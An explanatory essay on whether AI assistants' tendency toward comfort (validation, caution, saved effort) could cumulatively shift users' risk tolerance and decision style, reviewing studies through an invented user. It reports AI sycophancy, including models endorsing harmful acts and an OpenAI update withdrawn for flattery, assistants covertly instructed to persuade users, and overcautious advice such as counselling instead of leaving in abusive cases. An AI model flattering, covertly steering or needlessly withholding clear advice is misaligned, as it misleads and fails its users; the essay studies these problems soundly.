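# Cumulative effects of AI assistants on their users over months of use

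## The claim and its four premises

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to write code and summarise meetings, but also to get advice about their own lives. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, put requests for such advice at roughly 6% of a large sample of conversations from March and April of that year. Health made up 27% of these requests, careers 26% and relationships 12%. Some researchers worry that months of replies might leave a person more cautious, less able to cope with setbacks, or less inclined to decide alone, even if no single reply does any harm. There is little direct evidence on these outcomes.

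Hanna, an invented user, is a payroll clerk. In January a smaller firm offers her a job with better pay and less security. Her assistant sets out both sides fairly, adds that there is nothing wrong with valuing stability, and drafts a note asking the firm for more time. In March she quarrels with her sister, and the assistant tells her that her hurt makes sense and that she doesn't need to call until she feels ready. In June, after she has had headaches for two weeks, it tells her that most headaches are harmless, then lists warning signs and advises her to see a doctor if the headaches continue. She asks a hundred smaller questions in between, and a sensible friend could have given any of the answers she receives.

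Each reply is still a nudge toward comfort, meaning that it makes the easier, safer or more soothing option slightly more likely without removing any other. Hanna is free to take the job and to ring her sister tonight. Comfort here covers reassurance (the headaches), validation (the hurt), caution (the praise of stability) and saved effort (the drafted note). A reply can offer one of these without another. For example, "See a doctor tomorrow" is cautious but not soothing. If the replies lean the same way month after month, the assistant is steering Hanna, which means only that its influence on her has a consistent direction, whether or not anyone intended it.

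If Hanna received another offer in July and turned it down within the hour, that would be a single choice, whereas a disposition is a fairly stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations. The worry concerns three dispositions. Risk tolerance is how much uncertainty or possible loss a person accepts for a possible gain. Resilience is coping with or recovering from adversity better than its severity would predict. Decision style is a person's habitual way of deciding, for example by analysis, by intuition, by asking others or by putting it off. A cumulative effect on Hanna would be a change that grew with repeated exposure to the assistant and remained after the exposure stopped. If she stopped using the assistant in July and her dispositions had returned to what they were before by September, there was no cumulative effect, whatever she turned down in between.

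The argument that assistants have such effects on people's dispositions rests on four premises:

1. Assistants lean toward comfort.
2. The lean changes what users do or feel.
3. Those changes persist and add up.
4. They alter dispositions, and not only single choices.

The conclusion needs all four premises, and each can be true while the next is false. Hanna might get a soothing reply and ignore it. She might put off the job because of the reply, but the effect might be gone by March. She might come to rely on the assistant in every family quarrel and still be as bold as ever at work. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about a 24% chance.

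Evidence for one premise is also easily mistaken for evidence of the next. Audits of assistants' replies only provide evidence about whether those replies lean in a particular direction. Anthropic judged 9% of its guidance conversations sycophantic, and 25% of those about relationships, but says that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. Anthropic's article also cites a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found that people were very likely to adopt an AI's guidance. This supports the premise about what users do, but does not show whether any effect lasts.

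### Why checking single replies is not enough

A reviewer who read Hanna's conversations one at a time would pass every reply. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) calls the mistake of stopping there "trajectory neglect", which it defines as underestimating harms that depend on a history of use when assessors prioritize vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. In the paper's example, which resembles Hanna's quarrel, a user keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule, but the assistant keeps validating the same account across sessions.

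The reviewer cannot see this because it is a change in the user. They can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a slow loss of confidence leaves no comparable record. Timing can matter too. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares a user who raises signs of mental distress ten times in one conversation with a user who does so once a week for ten weeks. The amount of text is similar, but the single conversation may reflect curiosity, while the ten weeks may point to something worse.

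*Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a related distinction between a cap on how far a system may shift a person's preferences in one step and a cap on the total shift over a period. A system can stay within the cap on every step and still exceed a sensible total, because a hundred small shifts in the same direction add up to a large one. We would need to measure whether Hanna's shifts all go in the same direction and whether she drifts back between them.

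Li and colleagues warn just as firmly against the opposite mistake of treating a long record of soothing replies as proof of harm. Repetition can strengthen learning or provide useful support. Anyone who alleges harm has to name the bad outcome and examine how it relates to use of the assistant. Few have done so. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rated 1.5 million Claude conversations for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and argue that instances which look harmless individually will compound. But privacy rules limited them to single transcripts, so they measured how common such conversations are and only inferred the compounding.

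### Training on short-term ratings

One reason to expect assistants to lean toward comfort is how developers train them. A developer first trains a language model to predict very large amounts of text. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. As *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) describes it, the developer uses these choices to train a preference model, a second program that scores replies, and then adjusts the assistant to produce replies that score highly.

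The raters judge on the spot, so a rater looking at the reply about Hanna's job offer would never learn whether she regretted staying. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that relief and validation show up in such ratings immediately, while a person's long-term capacity to regulate their emotions is much harder to see. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that the outcomes people care about arrive late and are hard to observe at scale, so developers train on whatever signal is plentiful. There is some direct evidence that first impressions mislead. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, compared relationship-seeking versions of a model, which are warm, friend-like and invite a bond, with cold, formal versions. On a 100-point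 scale, users found the warm versions 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a training signal. The updated model became noticeably sycophantic, affirming users' views or actions whether or not they deserved it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have made the model sycophantic in combination, and that the company released the update because it scored well on tests, even though some testers felt something was off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

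Sycophancy and comfort overlap, but they are different, and sycophancy can encourage risk. OpenAI listed "urging impulsive actions" among the faults. If Hanna had written that she was dying to quit, the agreeable reply would have been the risky one. An assistant that mostly agrees with people could make bold users bolder and timid users more cautious, with no average effect on risk tolerance.

How much of a push the ratings give is less clear than the story suggests. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a small bias in raters grows during training. In the idealised case, the trained model gives reply *y* to prompt *x* with a probability proportional to

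π(*y*|*x*) · e^(β·*r*(*x*,*y*))

where π is the probability before this stage of training, *r* is the preference model's score, and β measures how hard the developer optimises for the score. With light optimisation, agreement rises if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. Some invented numbers show the size of the thing. Say the model soothes Hanna in half its replies, raters pick the soothing reply 55% of the time, and all soothing replies get the same score, as do all the others. Under the standard model of such choices the soothing replies then score about 0.2 higher. At β = 1 training lifts their share to 55%. At β = 5 it lifts it to 73%, with no change in what the raters want.

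So a lot depends on how biased raters are toward agreement, and the best measurement found them only mildly biased. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded replies in three large collections of human ratings. The share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Most often, the two replies tied on agreeableness. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. The researchers also found a source of agreement unrelated to ratings. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. That matters for Hanna if her assistant remembers the past six months.

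Human ratings do not fully explain these behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, taken from different stages of training. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, before any human had rated its answers. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects arose mostly in later training. Sharma and colleagues also found mixed evidence on ratings. Users gave the worrying conversations more thumbs-up than average, but optimising replies against a standard preference model did not much change how often worrying replies occurred.

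Developers now also train on written principles. Anthropic, for example, has one copy of Claude grade another's replies against a document of intended behaviour. It reports less sycophancy in the models it trained this way, though it cannot say how much of the drop the new training caused. Denton and colleagues point out that such methods still mostly evaluate isolated outputs. Most of this research is about agreement, and little of it tests whether raters like caution or saved effort, so the argument from training is fairly weak for those parts of comfort.

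### What else could explain a change in Hanna

Suppose Hanna does seem more timid in July than she was in January. A cumulative effect is one explanation among several.

If a researcher tests a user minutes after a consoling chat, her answer may reflect a mood that will be gone by morning. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had just shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. But they made that choice straight after the conversation, so the researchers could not rule out a recency effect. They then ran a month-long experiment with daily use.

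Alternatively, the January reply alone may have convinced Hanna that small firms are unstable. She may believe this for years, but the hundred later conversations would have added nothing to the effect, and a study would find the same change in people who had used the assistant once.

She may also have lost a particular skill. After six months of having notes drafted for her, Hanna could be worse at writing awkward emails but just as willing to take risks. Sharma and colleagues compare this to sailors losing the ability to navigate by the stars because they have GPS. Skill loss may matter in itself, and it could contribute to a change in disposition if the lost skill is something like settling a quarrel, but that link would need evidence.

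Selection is the hardest of these to exclude. Perhaps Hanna's firm announced layoffs in February, and anxiety led her to ask the assistant about everything. Her use and her timidity would then rise together even if the assistant had no influence on her. Li and colleagues cite as a warning a four-week trial in which Fang and colleagues assigned people different kinds of chatbot and conversation. These assignments made no significant difference to the outcomes, but people who used the chatbot more fared worse. Because they chose how much to use it, this pattern cannot establish that extra use caused the worse outcomes. Comparing Hanna before and after she used the assistant would not settle the cause either, because people's goals also shift over months for reasons of their own, as Mitchell and colleagues note.

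### Randomisation and the size of an effect

The standard remedy for selection is randomisation, which means letting chance decide who gets which treatment. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, in anxiety, in job security and in traits nobody measured. If they differ afterwards by more than chance would produce, the treatment caused the difference. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of the model ranging from very cold to very warm, and each person talked to their version every weekday for four weeks. Comparing the versions shows what warmth does, but not what having an assistant does, because everyone in the trial had one. Randomisation also protects less well against selection when people drop out, especially if the treatment affects who leaves.

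Studies report differences on different scales, so researchers convert them to a common unit, the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much people differ from one another on an outcome. If scores on a risk-tolerance questionnaire average 50 with an SD of 20, and follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people score between 30 and 70. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the SD. If assistant users averaged 48 and a comparison group 50, d would be 0.1 in size.

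If a person like Hanna started at the 50th percentile, an effect of that size would move her to about the 46th. Neither she nor her sister would notice the change. Only a comparison of large groups could detect it, and researchers could not tell from d alone whether the effect was still growing or would last after people stopped using the assistant.

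## Whether assistants lean toward comfort

The first of the four premises is the easiest to test, because researchers can collect thousands of replies without waiting for anyone's disposition to change. Testing it is still difficult because the kinds of comfort can conflict. Suppose Hanna writes that she is sick of payroll and will resign tomorrow to open a bakery. One assistant offers validation and reassurance, telling her that her frustration makes sense and the plan sounds brave. Another urges caution and advises her to keep the job until she has sold bread at a market for a few weekends. A third saves her effort by writing the resignation letter.

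Each reply is comfortable in its way, but the praise and the letter make her more likely to resign, while the cautious reply makes her less likely to. An assistant could therefore lean toward all three kinds of comfort and leave her no more timid than before.

### Relationship advice

Validation and caution appear together most clearly in replies to people with relationship trouble. *Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026) compared replies from four models with the top-rated human comments on 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum where people describe problems with a partner and readers vote on the replies. Each post had drawn at least one substantial and well-rated comment. Each model received only the text of the post. A program then counted words and phrases from fixed lists in the model's reply and the top-rated comment.

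Some of the lists track permission to act, with phrases such as "you can leave" counted as action-oriented and phrases such as "you deserve better" or "that sounds really hard" counted as validating. The human comments contained about five action-oriented phrases for every validating one, while the models' replies contained about one action-oriented phrase for every four validating ones. Most of that reversal comes from sympathy, which the models expressed at over 100 times the commenters' rate. A model that gave permission to act as often as the commenters did would still score badly on this ratio if it also expressed sympathy often.

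Advice to leave is a clearer test of caution. It is measured here as the share of leaving words, such as "break up" and "walk away", among all leaving and staying words. The table shows this share for all posts and for 153 high-consensus posts, in which at least 70% of the human comments leaned toward leaving. These posts include cases of clear abuse, infidelity and threats to safety.

| Source of advice | All posts | High-consensus posts |
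|---|---|---|
| Top-rated Reddit comments | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

On the high-consensus posts, the models favoured leaving at roughly half the human rate. The gap remained even when the models recognised harm. On 891 posts that all four models classed as harmful situations, their share of leaving words was 0.39, against 0.64 for the commenters. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment told her to start making an exit plan, while GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

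On average, the models favored leaving about half as much as Reddit commenters did, on clear and unclear posts alike. Every model favored leaving more on the clearer posts, by between 40% and 70%, compared with 50% for the human comments. These results support a weaker claim than van Nuenen's interpretation that the models limit directive advice however clear the case is. The gap in points between the models and commenters also widens on the clearer posts partly because the study picked high-consensus posts by how often commenters used leaving words.

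The choice of Reddit as the comparison also matters. Voters on this forum reward blunt certainty. Van Nuenen chose it because its norms are extreme and easy to measure, and doesn't claim that its advice is good. Commenters hear one side of the story and can't check whether the poster has anywhere to go. Compared with a friend or a counsellor, the models might look only slightly cautious. They were also small, cheap models, none of them from Anthropic. Word counts are a crude measure too, since "leave him and communicate through a lawyer" would score 0.5 even though it advises leaving.

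The models' caution seems to be partly a default rather than an inability. When they had to answer 500 of the posts as a forum commenter would, the gap in exit advice shrank by 38%, but the gap in the balance between action and validation grew.

### A preference for doing nothing

In psychology, omission bias means judging harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. *OMIT the Action* (2026) gives the example of a model that advises letting a scheduled operation go ahead but advises against scheduling the same operation if none is planned. Researchers test for the bias by posing each decision in two versions, where acting in one has the same outcome as doing nothing in the other. They count a bias only if the model chooses to do nothing both times, because a model that consistently favored or opposed the operation would act in one of the two.

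*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports a stronger bias toward inaction in models than in people. As Dolan (2025) recounts in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the researchers first gave 13 moral dilemmas to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and to 285 Americans. The models favoured inaction more, even where acting might have helped more people. They showed the bias again in everyday dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to help a roommate, but the human participants did not.

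The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. If Hanna asked whether to accept the new job, she might get a no, and if she asked whether to turn it down, she might get another. This bias would push her in different directions depending on her wording. It can also look like a preference for inaction, so it is reassuring that the researchers found both biases again in a second study with reworded dilemmas.

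Their last study looked at where the caution comes from by comparing versions of one model, Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, while the version that had only learned to predict text showed neither. Most of the evidence for the argument from training is about agreement, so this result adds some evidence about caution, though only from one model that is now old.

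In problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as saving water in a drought, the same models recommended sacrifice more often than people did, and sacrifice is rarely the comfortable option. Moral dilemmas also differ from Hanna's choice of employer, which harms nobody either way. Maier told Dolan that the team had not examined whether users follow such advice.

### The models' own attitudes to risk

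Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, tested the risk tolerance of 30 models with a gamble, a method economists often use. They asked each model how much of $10 it would put into an asset with an even chance of doubling the money or losing it. The answers ranged from cautious to bold but skewed toward caution overall. The researchers then trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, further to be harmless, helpful and honest. Most of its answers were risk neutral before this training, and 98% were risk averse afterwards. The model also invested less, and it stayed cautious even when instructed to love risk.

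This was striking evidence in 2024 that safety training makes models timid, but it came from one small model and one training recipe, and later tests do not show uniform caution. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o-generation and older models a standard questionnaire about risks in areas such as health and recreation. The models rated risks to health and morality as far more serious than people do, but when asked what they would actually do, they often showed less concern than people.

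That result points to a problem with all such tests. A model may act cautiously because it overestimates the danger, or because it avoids danger that it has judged correctly. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, separated the two. Six models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 100 people each flew a simulated drone through wind, sorted emergency patients and invested money. In every task they rated the risk from 0 to 100 and made a choice, which the researchers placed on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive. Each participant's risk attitude is then

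*A* = ∫₀¹ *E*(*x*) d*x*

where *x* is the perceived risk, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *E*(*x*) is the choice that the participant would be expected to make at that level. In other words, *A* is the average boldness of the choices across all levels of perceived risk. Someone who sees great danger everywhere but acts boldly anyway gets a high score.

People's scores ranged from strongly cautious to strongly aggressive, while the six models' scores fell in a narrow band near the human average. Five of the models ranked in nearly the same order, from cautious to aggressive, in all three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which was the most aggressive of the six in the drone task and the most cautious in the medical and investment tasks.

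If assistants gave advice in line with these choices, they would encourage timid users and restrain bold ones. It is far from certain that their advice would match, because the models were choosing for themselves. A model that invests cautiously may still encourage a user who takes more risk.

### Approval of rash plans

There is good evidence that AI assistants affirm users more often than people do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent 11,587 prompts to 11 models and measured how often the replies explicitly affirmed what the user had done or proposed to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people. The prompts included 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where readers judge who is at fault in a quarrel. Readers had ruled against the writer in all 2,000, but the models sided with the writer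 in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or irresponsible acts, which included pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

These counts probably miss some validation, since a reply can flatter by leaving things out. Bhattacharjee and colleagues classify it as sycophancy when a model doesn't mention a relevant concern because doing so would be uncomfortable. A friendly reply that didn't mention rent could reassure Hanna about her bakery as much as praise would.

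Cheng's and van Nuenen's findings seem to conflict, because the models that answered relationship posts did not simply take the user's side. Two of them urged users to consider their partner's feelings 10 and 32 times as often as commenters did. Timing may explain the difference. People on r/AmITheAsshole mostly ask about something they have already done, whereas many people on the relationship forum are wondering whether to do something drastic. A model that approves of past actions and hedges about future ones would produce both results. Neither study tested this.

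A single conversation with a validating model can change what people intend to do. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people recall a real conflict and discuss it for eight turns with either a sycophantic model or one that disapproved of their behaviour. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Two experiments with invented conflicts found larger effects. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Whether the wording was friendly or machine-like made no difference to these judgments, so the effect seems to come from the agreement rather than the tone.

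The comparison may overstate the effect in ordinary use. The experiments compared a sycophantic model with a critical one and had no group without AI, so they can't show that people would have done better alone. Participants also answered soon after reading or chatting.

Validating a user in a quarrel usually also supports the easier choice, which is not to apologise, whereas validating a rash plan does not. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) describes tests of six commercial models with invented users who were overconfident on weak evidence. One was a 29-year-old office worker with about 500 followers, $75 a month from essays and six months of savings, who wanted to quit and borrow money to write full-time. The researchers kept the facts identical and varied only whether the user expressed emotion. Five of the six models endorsed premature decisions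 more readily when the user was emotional, while Claude Opus showed no significant change.

A model can become less cautious as it becomes more comforting. *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (2026) reports the same trade-off from experiments with the instructions developers give a model. Mildly supportive instructions made replies more caring with little loss of safety. Instructions to validate the user strongly made replies sound warmer but do less to turn users away from harmful goals. The experiments tested single replies to invented questions, and the raters had no clinical training.

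In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had brought this behaviour to ChatGPT, a product with 500 million weekly users. OpenAI listed "validating doubts" and encouraging impulsive actions among the update's faults, so it might have told a user with doubts about a new job that the doubts were sound. Nobody knows how common either kind of reply was. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and its account gives no rates. The episode was also too short to show whether such replies have lasting effects on users.

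### Audits of current models

Many of the models in these studies are now old. The broadest audit of newer ones is Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They sent 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chat products in September 2026. The messages covered 30 decisions, such as how to split money between a savings account and a stock fund. Each decision appeared in two messages, with the user leaning a different way in each. Another AI model then counted the arguments in each reply for and against the user's leaning.

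In the audit, all 102 models gave more arguments for the option the user was leaning toward than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. Because the audit presented every decision with both leanings, it also shows that the same model will favor the stock fund for one user and the savings account for another, depending on which option each is leaning toward.

Chatting with an ordinary assistant brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,510 Americans make ten of the decisions each. Before each decision, participants either chatted for about three minutes with an ordinary assistant or a version instructed to be more sycophantic, or had no chat. Without a chat, people who leaned toward the higher option on a task ended up 1.03 SD above those who leaned toward the lower one. In a separate survey of 249 researchers, 82% predicted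 that a chat would widen this gap, as it should if sycophancy makes people more extreme. The ordinary assistant narrowed it to about 0.81 SD, even though 62% of its arguments favoured the user's leaning. With the more sycophantic version, the gap was about 1.0 SD, not reliably different from the gap without a chat.

People's views most likely moved closer together because 38% of the assistant's arguments still opposed the user's view, and some of those were new to the user. Views moved closer when the assistant gave a larger share of opposing arguments and more objective facts. Extra time to think does not seem to explain the change, since longer chats were not associated with larger shifts.

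This result is consistent with Cheng's. In both studies, people held to their own view more firmly after a more sycophantic chat than after a less sycophantic one. Only Conlon and Schwardmann could compare a chat with no chat, and in their study the ordinary assistant made people more moderate on balance. But the decisions they studied were mostly small, unfamiliar tasks in which a few facts can make a large difference. Someone who has brooded over a quarrel for weeks may be much less moved by a counterargument. We also can't tell from the study whether a chat makes people more cautious on average, because a higher answer meant more risk in some tasks and less in others. The narrowing was about the same in tasks with and without risk.

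Current models sometimes lean toward their own opinions rather than the user's. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested six models on 220 contested questions, from whether governments should cancel student debt to whether an employee should report a colleague's mistake. The user always stated a leaning. When users asked for advice on a decision of their own, all six models shifted toward the model's own position, though by very different amounts. An assistant that did this for months would be steering its users toward its own opinions, which they may or may not find comfortable.

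### Whether there is one direction

None of these audits measured how much effort assistants save their users. This is awkward to measure, because assistants are meant to do tasks such as drafting a note on request. To find a lean toward comfort, researchers would have to count how often a model takes over work the user had meant to do, or recommends the less demanding of two options. The little evidence on such recommendations is mixed. The models in Van Nuenen's study advised people to have difficult conversations and see counsellors, and those in Cheung's recommended sacrifices.

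Validation is the only kind of comfort with solid evidence across current models. The evidence for caution is decent in moral dilemmas and relationship advice, but it comes from older or cheaper models, and the more recent models given Sun's tests scored near the human average. Overall, assistants seem to share a tendency to agree with the user rather than to favor the safe option, though they sometimes hedge about drastic steps and occasionally give opinions of their own.

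An assistant that reinforces each user's existing leaning could make timid users more timid and bold users bolder without changing the average. To detect this, researchers would have to record how timid or bold each person was before they started using the assistant.

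## How small effects could add up or fade

Whether the effects of an assistant's lean toward comfort add up depends on how far each reply moves a person and how much of that change lasts until the next reply. Researchers have measured these two quantities for opinions and a few kinds of choice, but rarely for risk tolerance, resilience or decision style, so the best available figures come from related subjects.

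### The size of one nudge

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran a trial in which 2,302 UK residents talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received some advice about their hobbies. More than 60% said they had followed the advice even when the stakes were high.

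We can't tell from these rates how many people did something they would not have done without the advice. If Hanna's assistant advises her to see a doctor about a headache that won't go away, and she goes, she has followed its advice, but she might well have gone anyway. The control group doesn't settle this, because its members got different advice on a different subject. The participants also reported on their own behaviour, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

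*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with real money that found no clear effect of advice on donations. Participants were entered in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 first, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none. These differences could easily be due to chance, even though participants rated the AI's advice as far more convincing than the human advice, and the AI affirmed the user's plans in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers.

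However, the trial had only about 140 people in each group, too few to rule out a modest effect. The £4.60 gap between AI advice and no advice was roughly 0.2 SD, and the data favoured "no effect" over an effect by only 2.4 to 1. The trial could easily have missed a real effect of 0.05 SD toward keeping the money.

The AI may have moved people so little because it suggested modest donations. In the chat logs, when it named an amount, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. Yet when the researchers asked the same model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. It adapted to the user in conversation, so the models in Sun's tests may well give advice that differs from their own choices.

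### A simple model of accumulation

Suppose that each day of use moves Hanna's risk tolerance toward caution by *b*, measured in SD, and that a share *r* of whatever change has built up survives to the next day. After one day the change is *b*. After two days it is *b* + *br*, because a share *r* of the first day's shift is still there, and after three days it is *b* + *br* + *br*². After *n* days the sum is

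*b*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*)

As *n* grows, *r*ⁿ shrinks toward zero and the change approaches a ceiling of *b*/(1 − *r*). At the ceiling, Hanna loses as much of the accumulated change each day as the new nudge adds.

The table uses a nudge of 0.01 standard deviations (SD) a day, far too small for a normal trial to detect after one day. All changes are in SD.

| Share surviving each day (*r*) | Time for half to fade | Change after 7 days | Change after 90 days | Ceiling | Left 30 days after stopping on day 90 |
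|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 days | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| 0.97 | 23 days | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 69 days | 0.07 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

If *r* is 0.90, the change never exceeds 0.10 SD, however long Hanna uses the assistant, and it is nearly gone a month after she stops, so it would barely qualify as a cumulative effect. If *r* is 0.99, the change reaches about 0.60 SD after 90 days, enough to move her from the 50th percentile of risk tolerance to about the 27th, and most of it remains a month after she stops.

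Persistence matters more than the size of each nudge, in the sense that a small-looking difference in *r* has a large effect. With *r* at 0.90, each nudge would have to be six times as large to reach 0.60 SD. Halving the share that fades each day raises the ceiling exactly as much as doubling the nudge, but 0.90 and 0.99 look like similar numbers even though 10% fades each day at the first and only 1% at the second. The two are hard to tell apart after a week, when the change is 0.05 SD with *r* at 0.90 and 0.07 SD with *r* at 0.99. A week-long study could therefore measure the nudge very well and still leave the eventual effect uncertain by a factor of ten.

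The formula also adds the effects of replies about the job, the quarrel and the headaches into a single total. If each reply affects Hanna only on its own subject, the effects add up separately, and her overall risk tolerance might hardly change even if none of them faded.

### Eight weeks of small pushes

The closest thing to a direct test of many small nudges is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built their own assistant and recruited 3,160 registered American voters to use it. After four ordinary weeks, the assistant began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into a conversation. Eight weeks of this moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation openly devoted to the subject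 moved other participants by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect of the hidden arguments.

This is evidence against the idea that small effects add up easily, but people had very little exposure. The assistant brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject. A tendency to comfort users could appear in nearly every reply, whatever the topic. The experiment is therefore more informative about hidden political persuasion than about the effects of a habitual tone.

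Users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings for the argument went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but their views shifted no more. The difference, however, was only about one conversation per person. Timing seemed to matter more. The effect was 0.099 SD among people who had an opening within a day of the final survey and 0.059 SD among those who had one within a week. This is consistent with fading, but the comparison is only suggestive because users' own behaviour determined which group they fell into.

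Users also rated the persuasive assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less inclined to keep using it. They may be less resistant to an assistant that comforts them than to one that argues for a position. In the donation trial, people who found their adviser more sycophantic also rated it as less manipulative.

### How fast changes fade

Velez and colleagues also ran a side experiment that gives a rough value for *r*. They paid users to discuss social media with either a balanced assistant or one with hidden instructions to present social media favourably. Users of the second assistant came away with views of social media that were 0.168 SD more positive. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.101 SD, which is carryover, the part of an effect that persists after exposure ends. If the same share of the change had survived each day, *r* would be about 0.976.

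A study with a longer follow-up implies slower fading. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue for British policy positions in chats that typically lasted 14 minutes. Immediately afterwards, agreement was 12.9 points higher on a 100-point scale than after a non-political chat. At follow-up, typically ten months later, the difference was 1.9 points. If the effect faded at a constant daily rate, *r* would be about 0.994.

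The two values of *r* are inconsistent. With *r* at 0.976, almost none of the effect would remain after ten months. With *r* at 0.994, almost 90% would remain after three weeks, but only 60% did. The experiments covered different topics, so the comparison is loose, but the pattern would make sense if changes fade quickly at first and then slowly. The part that fades slowly could then accumulate. If 14% of every nudge were permanent, roughly the share that remained in Hackenburg's experiments, then 90 nudges of 0.01 SD would leave a change of about 0.13 SD after the rest had faded.

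Effects on action may be less durable. In another of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people could donate part of a £1 bonus after a chat. Those who had talked to a persuasive AI gave 21 pence more than those who had chatted about something else. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered a new donation decision and detected no effect of the earlier chat. This follow-up comes closer to measuring a disposition than the one on opinions, because people had to make a new choice instead of answering the same question again.

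Effects on mood seem to fade even faster. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, people who had just discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 points lower on a combined measure of well-being than people who had just discussed hobbies. At the follow-up, the gap was 0.02 points, indistinguishable from zero.

Skills can also partly recover between sessions. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a four-week study of how well people tell true information from false, reports that participants' unaided accuracy just after using an AI fell over the weeks. Their accuracy at the start of later sessions did not fall by a similar amount. Someone who tested them only at the end of each session would have seen a steady decline and might have thought it was lasting.

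### Habituation and outside influences

In the simple model, the ninetieth nudge is as strong as the first. But people often respond less to something the more they encounter it, which psychologists call habituation. If each day's nudge were 5% weaker than the last, their total could never exceed 0.20 SD, even if none of the change faded. With *r* at 0.99, the change would peak at about 0.14 SD around day 40 and fall to 0.10 SD by day 90, instead of reaching 0.60 SD.

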